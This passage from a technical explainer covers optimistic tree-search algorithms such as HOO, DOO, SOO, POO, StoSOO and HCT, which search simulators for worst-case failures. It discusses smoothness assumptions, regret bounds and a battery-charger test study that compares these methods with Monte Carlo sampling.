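| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | failure (1) | 1.677 | 2.677 |
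| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | safe (0) | 1.982 | 2.048 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 1 | failure (1) | 2.165 | 2.128 |

After the second run the right half has the higher bound, so HOO makes the next two runs there, one in each quarter. The fifth run goes to the left half, even though the only run there was safe. The right half has the higher average, 0.67 against 0, but its noise term is 0.96 after three runs, compared with 1.67 after one run on the left, so the left half's bound is now higher.

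Over a longer search, the averages have more influence on which run HOO chooses next. Bubeck and colleagues ran HOO with the same ν and ρ on a curve with several peaks, where each run returned only 0 or 1. After 1,000 and 10,000 runs, the tree was much finer where the curve was close to its maximum than elsewhere.

### Why HOO takes the smaller of two bounds

A cell is made up of its two children, so its maximum is the larger of their maxima. If each child's B is at least as high as the maximum in that child, the larger B is an upper bound for the whole cell. U is another upper bound for the cell, and when both bounds hold, the smaller one is tighter. With noise, the bounds hold only with high probability, because an unlucky series of runs can push any average too low.

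The minimum makes a difference once the children have many runs. Suppose that after 10,000 runs, a cell at depth 1 has T = 5,000 and an average of 0.40. Its noise term is 0.06 and its allowance is 0.5, so U = 0.96. One child has an average of 0.45 from 4,000 runs, and the other has 0.20 from 999. The allowance at depth 2 is 0.25, so their U-values are 0.77 and 0.59, and the parent's B is at most 0.77. If the other half of the parameter space has a B of 0.85, HOO goes there next. If HOO had used the parent's U-value of 0.96 instead, it would have wrongly chosen the first cell.

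A cell keeps B = U until both its children have had a run, because an untried child's bound is infinite. Bubeck and colleagues expect that taking the minimum lowers the bounds mostly near the root, where the allowances are largest.

### A bound that is too high to be useful

Consider a cell at depth 3 that has had 10 of the first 100 runs, with an average of 0.4 and the same ν = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The noise term is √(2 ln 100 / 10) = 0.960 and the allowance is 0.5³ = 0.125, so

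U = 0.4 + 0.960 + 0.125 = 1.485.

If κ lies between 0 and 1, this bound gives no information about the cell. With the same average, U would fall below 1 only if the cell had at least 41 of the 100 runs. In a deterministic simulator, DOO would get a bound of 0.525 from one run at the centre with κ = 0.4.

HOO can still rank cells by bounds above 1, but the number of runs then affects the ranking more than the scores do. A sibling of this cell with an average of only 0.1 would have a higher U after 5 runs (1.58), but not after 6 (1.46). In a deterministic simulator, the repeated visits HOO needs to reduce the noise term would be wasted, so Grujic and colleagues expected HOO and POO to be less efficient than DOO or SOO on their deterministic battery charger.

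Ruling out a violation takes far more runs when outcomes are random. Suppose κ is 0.6 everywhere, the threshold is 0.85, and the tester varies one parameter. Without noise, eight runs at the centres of the eight cells at depth 3 show that κ is at most 0.725. With noise, each of those cells needs a noise term below 0.125. If the total is about 10,000 runs, this takes roughly 1,180 runs per cell, or 9,400 altogether.

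The noise term is this large partly because it is very cautious. For a fixed number of runs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average falls short of the true mean by more than √(2 ln n / T) to 1/n⁴, which is one in 100 million when n = 100. HOO needs some of this caution because it compares many averages many times. But a tester who knows that the noise is small can reduce the term. Musavi and colleagues write it as √(2σ² ln n / T), where σ measures the size of the noise. With σ = 0.1, the bound in the example falls from 1.485 to 0.621. The experiments in *Online Stochastic Optimization under Correlated Bandit Feedback* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2014) multiply the upper bounds by a tuning factor, for both HOO and a newer algorithm. Such a factor can speed up the search, but if it is too small, the bounds are no longer valid.

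### Computing time, batches and shorter runs

Every new run changes ln n, which changes the U-value of every cell. The tree gains one cell per run, so the total number of updates grows with the square of the number of runs. The 4,000 runs of the battery study need about 8 million updates, which take little time compared with 4,000 simulations. A million runs of a very fast simulator would need 500 billion updates, which may take longer than the simulations.

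Bubeck and colleagues therefore also present *truncated HOO*, whose computation grows only as n log n. It replaces ln n with ln N, where N is the full budget. Because N does not change during the search, only the cells on the latest path need an update. Truncated HOO also limits the depth of the tree to the first level at which the allowance νρ^h is no larger than 1/√N. Even N runs at a single setting would leave an error of about that size, so smaller cells would add little accuracy.

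The depth limit in truncated HOO depends on ρ. With N = 1,000 and ν = 1, it is 5 levels for ρ = 0.5 and 10 for ρ = 0.71. If a tester with two parameters chooses 0.5 when 0.71 is right, the search stops at cells that span an eighth of one parameter's range and a quarter of the other's. κ could vary by as much as 0.18 within such a cell, about six times as much as the tester assumes. The tester must also set the budget in advance or restart the algorithm with the doubling trick.

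HOO-MB (mini-batch HOO) keeps the tree small in another way. It runs each chosen setting b times and records the average as a single result. With 1,000 runs and b = 10, the tree has 100 cells instead of 1,000, and the updates take about a hundredth of the time. The total information is about the same, because averaging ten independent runs cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth. The ten runs can also be done in parallel on different computers. However, the search tries only 100 distinct settings, and it uses ten runs even on a cell that one or two would have shown to be harmless.

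Musavi and colleagues use multi-fidelity HOO, which saves simulation time by shortening the runs. In a large cell, κ may vary by 0.5, so an error of similar size does little harm. The algorithm sets the length of each run so that the error from stopping early is about as large as the cell's allowance νρ^h, and adds that error to U. Runs near the root are therefore short, and they get longer as the cells shrink. In the car-following model, a short run can only underestimate the danger, because it can miss a later failure but cannot add one. Besides ν and ρ, the tester has to supply a function that gives the error for each run length.

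### Several copies of HOO with different ρ

HOO depends on ρ even more than DOO does, because it needs more runs to discover each mistake. In tests by Grill and colleagues on a difficult curve, HOO got stuck on a local maximum when ρ was too low and wasted runs in poor regions when it was too high.

Grill and colleagues' algorithm, POO, runs many copies of HOO side by side, all with the same ν but each with its own ρ. At the end, it picks the copy with the highest average score and reports a random setting from those the copy tried. A copy whose ρ suits the function soon concentrates its runs near the maximum, so its average is high. Grill and colleagues suspect that reporting the deepest setting instead of a random one would work better in practice.

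The tester still supplies upper limits for ν and ρ, although Grill and colleagues also describe how to raise them gradually during the search. The values of ρ are closer together near 1, because the loss from choosing too high a ρ grows fastest there. With four copies and an upper limit of 0.9, they are 0.66, 0.81, 0.87 and 0.90. The number of copies increases with the logarithm of the number of runs. For an upper limit of 0.9 and 1,000 runs, the formula requires at least 17 copies, and POO would use 32 because it doubles the number each time it needs more.

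Separate searches would then have only about 31 runs each. But the copies split the same tree, so they often select the same settings. Before a copy starts a simulation, POO checks whether another copy has already run that setting and reuses the result if so. In the experiment by Grill and colleagues with 100 copies, an average of only two needed a new run at each step. Reusing results works if every copy runs the same representative setting in a given cell, as in their modified HOO. If each copy drew a random setting from the cell, they would almost never pick the same one.

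POO does not give every copy all the results, because a copy would then hold many results from regions that other copies had chosen. Its T would be too high in those regions, and its noise term would be smaller than its own search justified. Grill and colleagues call the resulting error search bias.

Like the scheme with several copies of DOO, POO does not give the tester a reliable upper limit on κ.

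### StoSOO: SOO with repeated runs

StoSOO, by Valko and colleagues, needs neither ν nor ρ. It sweeps the tree from top to bottom like SOO, but runs a cell's central setting up to k times before splitting the cell. At each depth it looks for the leaf with the highest value of

b = average + √(ln(Nk/δ) / 2T),

where N is the budget and δ is a small probability of error. Like SOO, StoSOO uses no smoothness allowance and passes over the leaf if a cell already split in the same sweep has a higher b. Otherwise it runs the simulator there once more or, if the leaf has already had k runs, splits it.

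At the end, HOO reports the cell with the highest average result among the deepest cells it has split. It does not report the setting with the highest single result, because that result may be a fluke.

Valko and colleagues recommend k = N / (ln N)³, which gives 4 for 1,000 runs (3.03 rounded up) and 66 for 100,000. The noise term is 1.21 after four runs, more than the whole range of κ, and 0.40 after 66. Every cell with four runs has the same noise term, so the search in effect compares averages of four results. With pass/fail scores, these averages can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. StoSOO can therefore end a short search in the wrong region. Valko and colleagues saw large differences between repetitions on the "garland" function with 200 runs, when k was 2.

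They also compared StoSOO with a noisy version of DOO on another curve. DOO needs a semi-metric, and they tried two valid ones, one of which described the peak better. StoSOO did as well as DOO did with the better semi-metric.

### HCT: splitting only when the average is precise enough

HOO splits a cell after a single run, however noisy the result. The high-confidence tree algorithm (HCT), by Azar and colleagues, keeps running the same representative setting until the noise term is about as small as the cell's allowance. Until then, more runs at the same setting help because they reduce the noise, which is the main uncertainty. After that, the main uncertainty is how much κ varies within the cell, so it makes sense to split the cell.

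HCT uses the same B-values as HOO, but calculates a cell's U from only the runs at the cell's representative setting, rather than from all the runs inside the cell.

With ρ = 0.5, the allowance halves at each level, so the number of runs needed before a split quadruples. Using HOO's noise term with n = 1,000 and ν = 1, a cell needs 56 runs at depth 1, 222 at depth 2 and 885 at depth 3. A search with 1,000 runs therefore could not split any cell below depth 2, even if it never entered a wrong cell, and HCT's constants are stricter. With this ρ and budget, HCT would find little more than the general area of the worst case.

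HCT's advantages appear in long searches. Its tree's depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs, n, so its computing time grows with n log n. Truncated HOO matches this, but the tester must know the budget in advance, which HCT does not require. HCT recomputes all the bounds only when the number of runs has doubled. It also needs less memory than HOO, which stores one cell per run, and its guarantee holds under a slightly milder smoothness condition.

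Another version of HCT can handle runs that influence each other. HOO assumes that the noise in one run is independent of earlier runs. Grujic and colleagues start every simulation with an empty battery at 20°C, so one charge cannot affect the next, but on a physical test bench the battery might still be warm from the last test. This version of HCT repeats the chosen setting until its number of runs has doubled, which gives the effects of earlier settings time to fade. Azar and colleagues tested it on a simulated system whose state moved only a fifth of the way towards each new setting. It found the best setting, but truncated HOO did not.

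### Parameters that are not numbers

Some test parameters have no natural scale, such as the road surface or the type of vehicle ahead. HOO can handle them in principle, because Bubeck and colleagues require only that the two children together cover the parent cell. Their example is adjusting a radio transmitter's power while also choosing a transmission protocol.

The tester has to decide where in the tree to separate the categories. Suppose the same speeds give a κ of 0.3 on a dry road and 0.7 on a wet one. If the first cut separates dry from wet, each half can then be divided by speed. If the tree cuts the speeds four times first, a cell at depth 4 still contains both surfaces, and κ differs by 0.4 within it, but the allowance with ν = 1 and ρ = 0.5 is only about 0.06. HOO could then give up on a cell after mostly dry runs and miss the danger on the wet road. Separating many categories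 at the top also has a drawback, because HOO must explore the speeds afresh in each one.

*HyHooVer* (2023) introduces HyHOO (hybrid HOO), which extends HOO to systems that combine continuous and discrete components. HyHOO searches over the possible starting states or parameters of these systems, and the rest of each run is random, as in the car-following model.

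## What must be true for the guarantees to hold, and what do they promise?

For DOO, SOO and HOO, the gap between κ at the reported setting and its true maximum provably shrinks as the budget grows. The proofs assume that κ falls off gradually around a worst-case input and that the partition tree's cells have a suitable size and shape. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the simulator. A finite number of runs can disprove them but not prove them, so a tester has to rely partly on knowledge of the system.

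### The assumptions

κ must not drop too fast around at least one of its highest points. Let x* be a setting at which κ reaches its maximum. Munos assumes that for every other setting x

κ(x*) − κ(x) ≤ ℓ(x*, x),

where ℓ is a semi-metric, a distance-like function that is symmetric and is zero only between a setting and itself. Ordinary distance qualifies. So does squared distance, although it breaks the triangle inequality (from 0 to 2 it is 4, but the two steps through 1 add up to only 2). The inequality limits κ only from below and only relative to x*, so κ may jump or oscillate elsewhere. The tester should ask how far κ could fall if the worst run changed slightly, say by 0.1 metres per second in the front car's starting speed.

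Cells must also shrink at a steady rate. The diameter of a cell is the largest value of ℓ between any two settings in it, and at depth h it must satisfy

diameter ≤ νρ^h.

The question here is whether the cuts keep narrowing the range of every parameter that affects κ.

Cells must be well shaped, which means that each one contains a ball of comparable size. For some ν₂ > 0 that is the same at every depth, each cell at depth h must have a point c such that

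every x with ℓ(c, x) < ν₂ρ^h lies in the cell.

Without this condition, any number of thin cells could fit into the region near the maximum, and the search might have to try them all. The tester should check whether some cells become much longer in one direction than in another, relative to how fast κ changes in each direction.

For noisy simulators, the proofs also require scores within a known range and noise that is independent from run to run. The tester can check this fairly directly by repeating one setting with new random seeds.

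Grill and colleagues replace the conditions on ℓ with a single one. For every depth h and every setting x in the cell that contains x*,

κ(x) ≥ κ(x*) − νρ^h.

Grill and colleagues argue that ℓ only links the function to the tree, since the algorithms use only ν, ρ and the cells. A tester can then just check whether the possible drop in κ within the cell around the worst case shrinks by a constant factor at each level. They give 1/ln x near x = 0 as a function that falls too steeply for any ν and ρ.

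A search can sometimes reveal that its allowance is too small, because no run can exceed DOO's highest optimistic bound if the allowance is valid. In the tent example with a quarter of the correct allowance, that bound was 0.9991 after nine runs. Four more runs brought the best κ to 0.9997, above the bound.

### Three degrees of smoothness

Older methods assume that κ changes slowly everywhere. HOO makes a weaker assumption, and DOO and SOO make weaker ones still. In the table, "gap" means how far κ at a given setting is below its maximum.

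| Condition | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz | \|κ(x) − κ(y)\| ≤ ℓ(x, y) for all x, y | no jumps anywhere |
| Weak Lipschitz (HOO) | gap(y) ≤ gap(x) + max{gap(x), ℓ(x, y)} for all x, y | jumps, but smaller ones near the top |
| Local smoothness (DOO, SOO) | gap(x) ≤ ℓ(x*, x) for all x | any behaviour that stays above this limit |

Suppose the maximum κ is 1. Under the weak Lipschitz condition, settings right next to one with κ = 0.95 must have κ of at least 0.90, because the gap to the maximum can at most double. Right next to a setting with κ = 0.5, κ can drop to 0. A narrow spike to 0.95 far from the worst case, with κ = 0.2 on both sides, would violate the weak Lipschitz condition but not local smoothness.

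HOO needs the stronger condition because it may run any setting in a cell and averages the results, so a sharp drop beside a good setting would lower the average. DOO and SOO always run one fixed setting per cell.

Even an ordinary rounded peak can break the weak Lipschitz condition. One example is κ = 1 − x² with squared distance as ℓ. At x = 0.2 the gap is 0.04. The setting y = 0.4 is at a squared distance of 0.04 from x, so its gap should be at most 0.08, but it is 0.16. Bubeck and colleagues prove their bounds again under a looser condition, which has to hold only near the maxima and allows the gap an extra factor, equal to 2 in this case. To use it, they modify HOO to start from a deeper level of the tree, skipping the largest cells.

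Grill and colleagues instead make HOO run a fixed representative setting in each cell and state that local smoothness is then enough. Shang, Kaufmann and Valko (2018), in *Adaptive black-box optimization got easier*, question whether HOO has this guarantee but prove it for HCT. HOO can grow a very deep tree with too many cells that are neither near-optimal nor clearly bad, whereas HCT limits its depth. A tester who can justify assuming only local smoothness therefore has better grounds for running POO with copies of HCT than with copies of HOO.

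### Cutting a box into suitable cells

Halving each cell along its longest side, as Grujic and colleagues did for the battery charger, meets both cell conditions. Bubeck and colleagues show this for ℓ(x, y) = b‖x − y‖^a, where ‖x − y‖ is Euclidean distance and the D parameters all run from 0 to 1.

After D cuts, every side is half as long. After uD cuts, every side has length 1/2^u, and after k more cuts, k of the sides are half that length. The diagonal of the cell is then

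√(D − 3k/4) / 2^u,

and its diameter is b times the diagonal to the power a. Every D levels the diagonal halves, so the diameter shrinks by a factor of 2^a. Spread over D levels, this gives

ρ = 2^(−a/D).

Setting ν = b(2√D)^a makes the bound hold at the depths in between. The cells are also well shaped. Their longest side is never more than twice the shortest, so a ball at the cell's centre with a radius of a quarter of the longest side always fits inside.

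ρ moves closer to 1 as the number of parameters grows. For a = 1, it is 0.5 with one parameter, 0.71 with two and 0.93 with ten. With ten parameters, the allowance takes ten levels to halve.

Suppose the tree for the braking case cuts only the starting speed. After ten levels of cuts there are 1,024 strips, each 0.008 metres per second wide but still covering all final speeds from 15 to 20. The diameter stops shrinking, so no ρ below 1 is valid. Every cell centre has a final speed of 17.5, so DOO and SOO would never try any other.

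A tree can also break only the condition on shape. Suppose it cuts the starting speed twice for every cut of the final speed, with both ranges scaled to length 1. After 3m cuts the cells measure 1/4^m by 1/2^m. Their diameter shrinks at a steady rate, halving every three cuts, but they become ever thinner. If κ falls in proportion to distance from the maximum, the region within 1/2^m of the maximum has an area of roughly 1/4^m, while each cell has an area of 1/8^m. About 2^m cells then remain candidates for expansion, whereas with well-shaped cells the number would stay constant.

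### The near-optimality dimension

The proofs measure the difficulty of a search by how the number of competing cells grows with depth. Grill and colleagues count the cells at depth h that contain a setting within 2νρ^h of the maximum. The *near-optimality dimension*, d, is the smallest number for which some constant C satisfies

number of near-optimal cells at depth h ≤ C·ρ^(−dh)

at every depth. If there are never more than six such cells, d = 0 and C can be 6. If the number doubles at each level and ρ = 0.5, then d = 1. Bubeck and colleagues and Munos use a similar definition, in which they count how many separate balls of radius ε, measured by ℓ, fit into the set of settings whose gap is at most proportional to ε. That number grows like ε^(−d).

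Bubeck and colleagues work out d for κ(x) = 1 − ‖x‖^a, with a ≥ 1. The settings with a gap of at most ε form a ball of radius ε^(1/a). If the tester chooses the matching ℓ = ‖x − y‖^a, a ball of ℓ-radius ε also has an ordinary radius of ε^(1/a), so only a fixed number of such balls fit, and d = 0. With plain distance as ℓ, the small balls have radius ε, and the number that fit is about

(ε^(1/a) / ε)^D = ε^(−(1 − 1/a)D).

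So d = (1 − 1/a)D. For a rounded peak (a = 2) and two parameters, d = 1. At ε = 0.01 the near-optimal region has a radius of 0.1, and about 100 balls of radius 0.01 fit into it. With ten parameters, d = 5 and about 10 billion fit. Because d depends on the assumed smoothness as well as on κ, the same function can have different values of d.

Valko and colleagues show that d = 0 whenever κ near its maximum lies between two curves of the same order, for example if its gap below the maximum is between c‖x − x*‖² and ‖x − x*‖² for some c between 0 and 1. Bartlett and colleagues say, citing Munos, that this covers the vast majority of functions people optimise in practice, and that the published examples with d > 0 are carefully engineered.

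That is too generous for safety testing. Grill and colleagues mention κ = 1 − |x| − y² as a function with d > 0 for the usual partition, and a simulator could plausibly produce something like it. The worst case may lie at the limit of one parameter's range, where κ is still rising linearly, and in the middle of another's, where the peak is rounded. If x and y are cut equally often, d is 1/2. Cutting x twice for every cut of y, the pattern that failed above, makes the cells match this function's shape and brings d back to 0. A tester who knows that κ is more sensitive to one parameter can therefore cut that parameter more often.

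In other cases d is large even though the problem is easy. The battery charger's κ stays at 1 past a fatal value. If the settings that reach 1 fill a region of nonzero volume, the number of near-optimal cells doubles at every level, and d takes its largest possible value, D/a. But the search has zero simple regret as soon as one run lands in that region.

### The rates

In the table, n is the number of splits for the three deterministic methods and the number of runs for the three noisy ones. The entries show how fast simple regret shrinks, without constant factors.

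| Method | Simulator | d = 0 | d > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOO | deterministic | ρ^(n/C) | n^(−1/d) |
| SOO | deterministic | ρ^(√n/C) | n^(−(1−ε)/d), for any small ε > 0 |
| SequOOL | deterministic | ρ^(n/(C ln n)) | n^(−1/d), up to logarithms |
| HOO | noisy | √(ln n / n) | (ln n / n)^(1/(d+2)) |
| POO | noisy | ln n / √n | (ln² n / n)^(1/(d+2)) |
| StoSOO | noisy | ln² n / √n | no bound |

DOO achieves its rate because it splits only cells whose optimistic bound reaches the true maximum. When d = 0, there are at most C such cells at each depth, so n splits take the tree to a depth of at least n/C − 1, and the error is at most the allowance at that depth. When d > 0, the number of such cells grows geometrically with depth, so the depth grows only with the logarithm of n and the error shrinks as a power of n.

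SOO's sweeps can take C·h_max splits, rather than C, to clear C cells at one depth, so with h_max = √n the guaranteed depth is about √n/C. SequOOL's guaranteed depth is only a logarithmic factor below n/C. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions*, obtain rates of the same form as SequOOL's for problems where a decision changes the data that determine its quality.

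With noise, the error shrinks much more slowly. Telling apart two cells whose averages differ by νρ^h takes about 1/(νρ^h)² runs, and this is where the extra 2 in the exponent comes from. Bubeck and colleagues state their result for HOO as cumulative regret of order

n^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (ln n)^(1/(d+2)),

and dividing by n gives the simple regret in the table. They also show that HOO cannot be improved by much in general. If ℓ is a true metric and the parameter space has dimension D under it, no algorithm can guarantee cumulative regret below the order of n^((D+1)/(D+2)) for all weakly Lipschitz functions. With ten parameters this amounts to an average regret per run of n^(−1/12), and reaching 0.1 would take about 10¹² runs.

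POO does not need the values of ν and ρ, and its bound is worse than a perfectly tuned HOO's by a factor of at most √(ln n), which is 2.6 for 1,000 runs and 3.7 for a million. The factor is smaller when d is larger. StoSOO has a proven rate only for d = 0, so its guarantee does not cover a function like 1 − |x| − y² with equal cuts.

All three noisy methods use a noise range that the tester fixes in advance, and their bounds do not improve if the actual noise is smaller. Bartlett and colleagues therefore designed StroquOOL, a noisy version of SequOOL that uses no confidence bounds. Its error is smaller when the actual noise range is smaller, and without noise and with d = 0 it shrinks almost exponentially as n grows. However, its schedule includes more logarithmic factors, so with n = 1,000 the tree can be at most six levels deep.

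### What a rate means for 1,000 runs

A rate describes how the error shrinks as the budget grows. When d > 0, halving the error takes 2^d times as many splits in a deterministic simulator and 2^(d+2) times as many runs in a noisy one. For d = 1, these factors are 2 and 8. When d = 0 and there is no noise, halving the error takes a fixed number of additional splits, for example about 20 if C = 10 and ρ = 0.71.

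The tester would also need the constants to know how large the error is after 1,000 runs. The table shows the bounds for 500 two-way splits with ν = 1, ρ = 0.71 and d = 0. The papers define C slightly differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| C | DOO | SOO (h_max = √t) | SequOOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.04 | above 1 | 0.60 |

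If κ runs from 0 to 1, an error bound above 1 gives no information. With the same budget and rate, the bound can be close to 0 or above 1, depending on C. C also accounts for most of the effect of the number of parameters. In the example by Valko and colleagues, the gap lies between c·ℓ and ℓ, where ℓ is the largest difference in any one parameter, and C is about (1/c)^D for D parameters. For c = 0.2, this is 25 with two parameters and 625 with four, already more than the number of splits.

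The constants for HOO are far worse. Bubeck and colleagues give them explicitly for κ = 1 − ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the largest coordinate. With two parameters, the theorem applies only from about 16,000 runs, and its bound drops below the regret of a search that scores 0 on every run only after about 880 million runs. This does not show that HOO is slow, because the proof has to cover every function in the class and uses loose bounds at each step. But knowing that the regret grows like √n, whatever the number of parameters, does not help in deciding whether 1,000 runs are enough. Bubeck and colleagues note that the constant grows exponentially with D, which they consider natural because the algorithm has to explore the whole space first.

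The rates cannot certify that a product is safe, because nobody knows C in advance. DOO's cap is more useful for certification because it requires a valid allowance, but you don't need to know C or d to use it.

### The cost of wrong smoothness parameters

If ν or ρ is too small, the allowance no longer covers the drop around x*, and none of the bounds apply. If the parameters are too large, the bounds still hold but with a higher d.

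Grill and colleagues calculate by how much. If the best value is ρ* and the tester uses a larger ρ with K-way splits, d increases by at most

ln K · (1/ln(1/ρ) − 1/ln(1/ρ*)).

If each split is two-way, ρ* = 0.5 and d = 0 at ρ*, then using ρ = 0.71 raises d to at most 1, and using ρ = 0.9 raises it to at most 5.6. For a noisy simulator and 1,000 runs, the factor n^(−1/(d+2)) is 0.03 at d = 0, 0.10 at d = 1 and 0.40 at d = 5.6. Setting ν too high does not change the exponent, but it multiplies the error. In the bound for POO, with an upper limit of 0.9 for ρ, doubling the upper limit for ν multiplies the constant by about 96.

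Even a cautious choice can remove DOO's advantage over an evenly spaced grid. Munos compares the two for κ = 1 − ‖x‖^α when the tester assumes an exponent β instead of the true α. The grid's error shrinks like n^(−α/D) and DOO's like n^(−αβ/(D(α−β))), so DOO has the better rate only if α < 2β. If a tester with two parameters assumes a straight slope (β = 1) when the peak is round (α = 2), both errors shrink like 1/n. With β = 1.5, DOO's error shrinks like 1/n³. SOO does not have this problem, because its bound holds for the best ℓ that fits. For this function, SOO's bound is better than both the grid's and DOO's, unless the tester knows α exactly.

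These comparisons are between upper bounds, and measured errors can follow a different pattern. In tests by Grill and colleagues on a difficult one-dimensional curve, HOO did best with ρ = 0.66, although the theory recommends about 0.71. After 500 runs, its simple regret was half that of HOO with no smoothness allowance (ρ = 0). Setting ρ slightly below the recommended value did no harm in this test, but the proof does not hold for such a value.

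### Why nobody can adapt for free when every run counts

POO and SequOOL do not require the smoothness as an input, yet their simple regret is within logarithmic factors of that of methods that do. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018) proved in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* that no strategy can achieve this for cumulative regret.

Low cumulative regret on smooth functions leaves few runs for exploration. An algorithm whose total regret is at most B on every smooth function can make only about B/g runs in regions where κ is at least g below the maximum. A rougher function may be identical except for a narrow, higher peak in one of those regions. The algorithm will probably miss that peak, and it then loses the difference between the two maxima on almost every run. An algorithm that explores enough to find such peaks wastes runs whenever the function is smooth.

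Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, calculates the exact price for one parameter. The gap is at most L|x − x*|^α, and the tester knows neither L nor α. If the regret grows like n^θ, the lowest exponents that a single algorithm can achieve for all α are

θ(α) = max(m, 1 − mα/(α + 1)),

where the tester picks m between 1/2 and 1. The table compares two choices with the best exponent for a known α.

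| α | α known | m = 1/2 | m = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With m = 2/3 the algorithm is as good as possible for α = 1 but does worse than it could at the other two values. No choice of m matches the first column at every α. For α = 1 and a million runs, exponents of 0.67 and 0.75 give regrets of about 10,000 and 32,000, ignoring constants. Hadiji also gives an algorithm that reaches these exponents up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the tree methods, it starts with many small cells and moves to fewer, larger ones, and it keeps a record of where its earlier runs went.

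Later work has extended the impossibility result without overturning it. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves a similar theorem for problems where the best choice depends on information the player sees before each round. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that Locatelli and Carpentier's strategy for matching their lower bound has to know both candidate exponents, and looks for one that works over a continuous range of exponents. *Active Bipartite Ranking with Smooth Posterior Distributions* (2026) still cites the impossibility result as the state of knowledge on cumulative regret.

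The argument does not apply to simple regret, because simple regret does not penalise exploration. A tester looking for one worst case can therefore leave the smoothness unspecified and still get nearly the same convergence rate. The theorem matters mainly to a tester who wants as many critical runs as possible.

Hadiji notes that full adaptation is still possible when the near-optimality dimension is zero or when the player knows the value of the maximum. The battery charger may meet the second condition. Its κ cannot exceed 1, so the tester knows the maximum once any run scores 1.

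## Do these methods find more failures than random sampling?

The proven bounds are too loose to predict what a few thousand runs will find, so only experiments can answer this question. The most detailed test against plain Monte Carlo is the battery-charger study by Grujic and colleagues. Every optimistic method in it found between 14 and 136 times as many critical events as random sampling did with the same budget. Those ratios are weak evidence of how soon a tester would have found the first failure, or how well the runs outline the failing region.

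### How the charger can fail

OFFIS, a research institute, ran the study with AKKA, an engineering company that supplied a simulation model of an electric car's battery and its charging system. The software chooses the charging current from the battery's temperature and state of charge. The battery gets all the current the grid connection can deliver when it is between 5 and 40 °C and between 5% and 85% full. Below 5 °C it gets 30 amperes to warm it up, and otherwise it gets 20 amperes. If the temperature or voltage leaves its permitted range, charging pauses until the battery recovers.

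The tester may set two numbers, the ambient temperature (−5 to 40 °C) and the maximum available current (10 to 100 amperes), which both stay constant during a run. The system has two requirements. Charging must take no more than 7.2 hours, and the battery must not get hotter than 51 °C. These pull against each other, as the model's heat equation shows:

heat capacity × rate of temperature change = R·I² + A·h·(T_amb − T_bat)

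The first term on the right is the heat that the current I produces in the battery's internal resistance R. It grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heating. The second term is the heat exchanged with the surrounding air, where A is the battery's surface area and h describes how well it sheds heat. In hot air the battery loses little heat this way, and pausing to cool down makes charging take longer.

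Grujic and colleagues scored each requirement separately and took the larger score as κ:

κ_time = min(charging time / 9 h, 1)

κ_temp = min((highest battery temperature + 5 °C) / 68.75 °C, 1)

A weighted sum could miss a failure. If a run took nine hours but the battery never warmed above its initial 20 °C, κ_time would be 1 and κ_temp 0.36. Their plain average, 0.68, would fall below the threshold of 0.8, while the larger score, 1, would exceed it.

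A charging time of 7.2 hours gives exactly 0.8, as intended, but the temperature formula reaches 0.8 at 50 °C instead of 51 °C. A run that peaks at 50.5 °C therefore counts as critical although it meets the requirement. The error is on the cautious side and applies to every method.

The formulas also explain why κ can never be below 0.36, since every run starts with an empty battery at 20 °C. κ stays near 0.36 over much of the parameter space where temperature and current are low. It rises when the current drops below about 17 amperes, because charging slows down, and when the current is high, because the battery heats up. Over a wide middle region κ is fairly flat, because the software reduces the current whenever the battery gets too warm. That protection fails only in one corner of the rectangle, where the air is very hot and the available current is high.

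### The counts

Each method had a budget of 4,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo, repeated five times, found 28, 31, 24, 32 and 32 critical events, an average of 29.4, or about 0.7% of the runs. SOO found 3,163 with the depth limit t^0.6 and 3,177 with each of the three looser limits. The table shows the other three methods, all with ν = 1. For POO, ρ is the upper limit on the values used by its copies of HOO. The last column is calculated as explained below.

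| ρ | HOO | POO | DOO | ρ³ − ρ⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,064 | 2,023 | 3,985 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 2,041 | 1,774 | 3,981 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 1,930 | 1,676 | 3,979 | 0.027 |
| 0.4 | 1,874 | 1,255 | 3,967 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 1,576 | 980 | 3,965 | 0.117 |
| 0.6 | 1,008 | 905 | 3,957 | 0.188 |
| 0.7 | 579 | 787 | 3,937 | 0.261 |
| 0.8 | 422 | 811 | 3,933 | 0.302 |
| 0.9 | 633 | 801 | 3,641 | 0.251 |
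| 0.99 | 2,132 | 1,036 | 3,985 | 0.038 |

Little of the spread in the HOO column is due to chance. HOO picks a random setting within each chosen cell, so Grujic and colleagues repeated three of its configurations five times each. The average counts were 1,925 for ρ = 0.3, 1,005 for 0.6 and 632 for 0.9, with standard deviations of 16, 10 and 6. DOO and SOO would give the same result every time, so they needed only one run. The counts are therefore reliable for this charger, but they all come from a single function of two parameters.

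### Why the middle values of ρ did worst

HOO did well at both ends of the range of ρ and badly in between, because ρ determines how strongly it favours large cells over small ones. A cell at depth 3 covers an eighth of the parameter space, while a cell at depth 7 covers 1/128, or 0.8%, which is about the size of the failing region. The difference between their allowances, ρ³ − ρ⁷, is roughly the advantage that a large harmless cell has over a small critical one.

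At both ends of the range of ρ, the head start is tiny, so HOO is greedy like DOO and stays in the failing corner. With ρ = 0.8 the head start is 0.30, so a large cell with κ = 0.7 looks as good as a small one with κ = 1, and HOO keeps sampling the large cell. The worst count in the table goes with the largest head start, and the other counts get worse in almost exactly the order that the head start increases.

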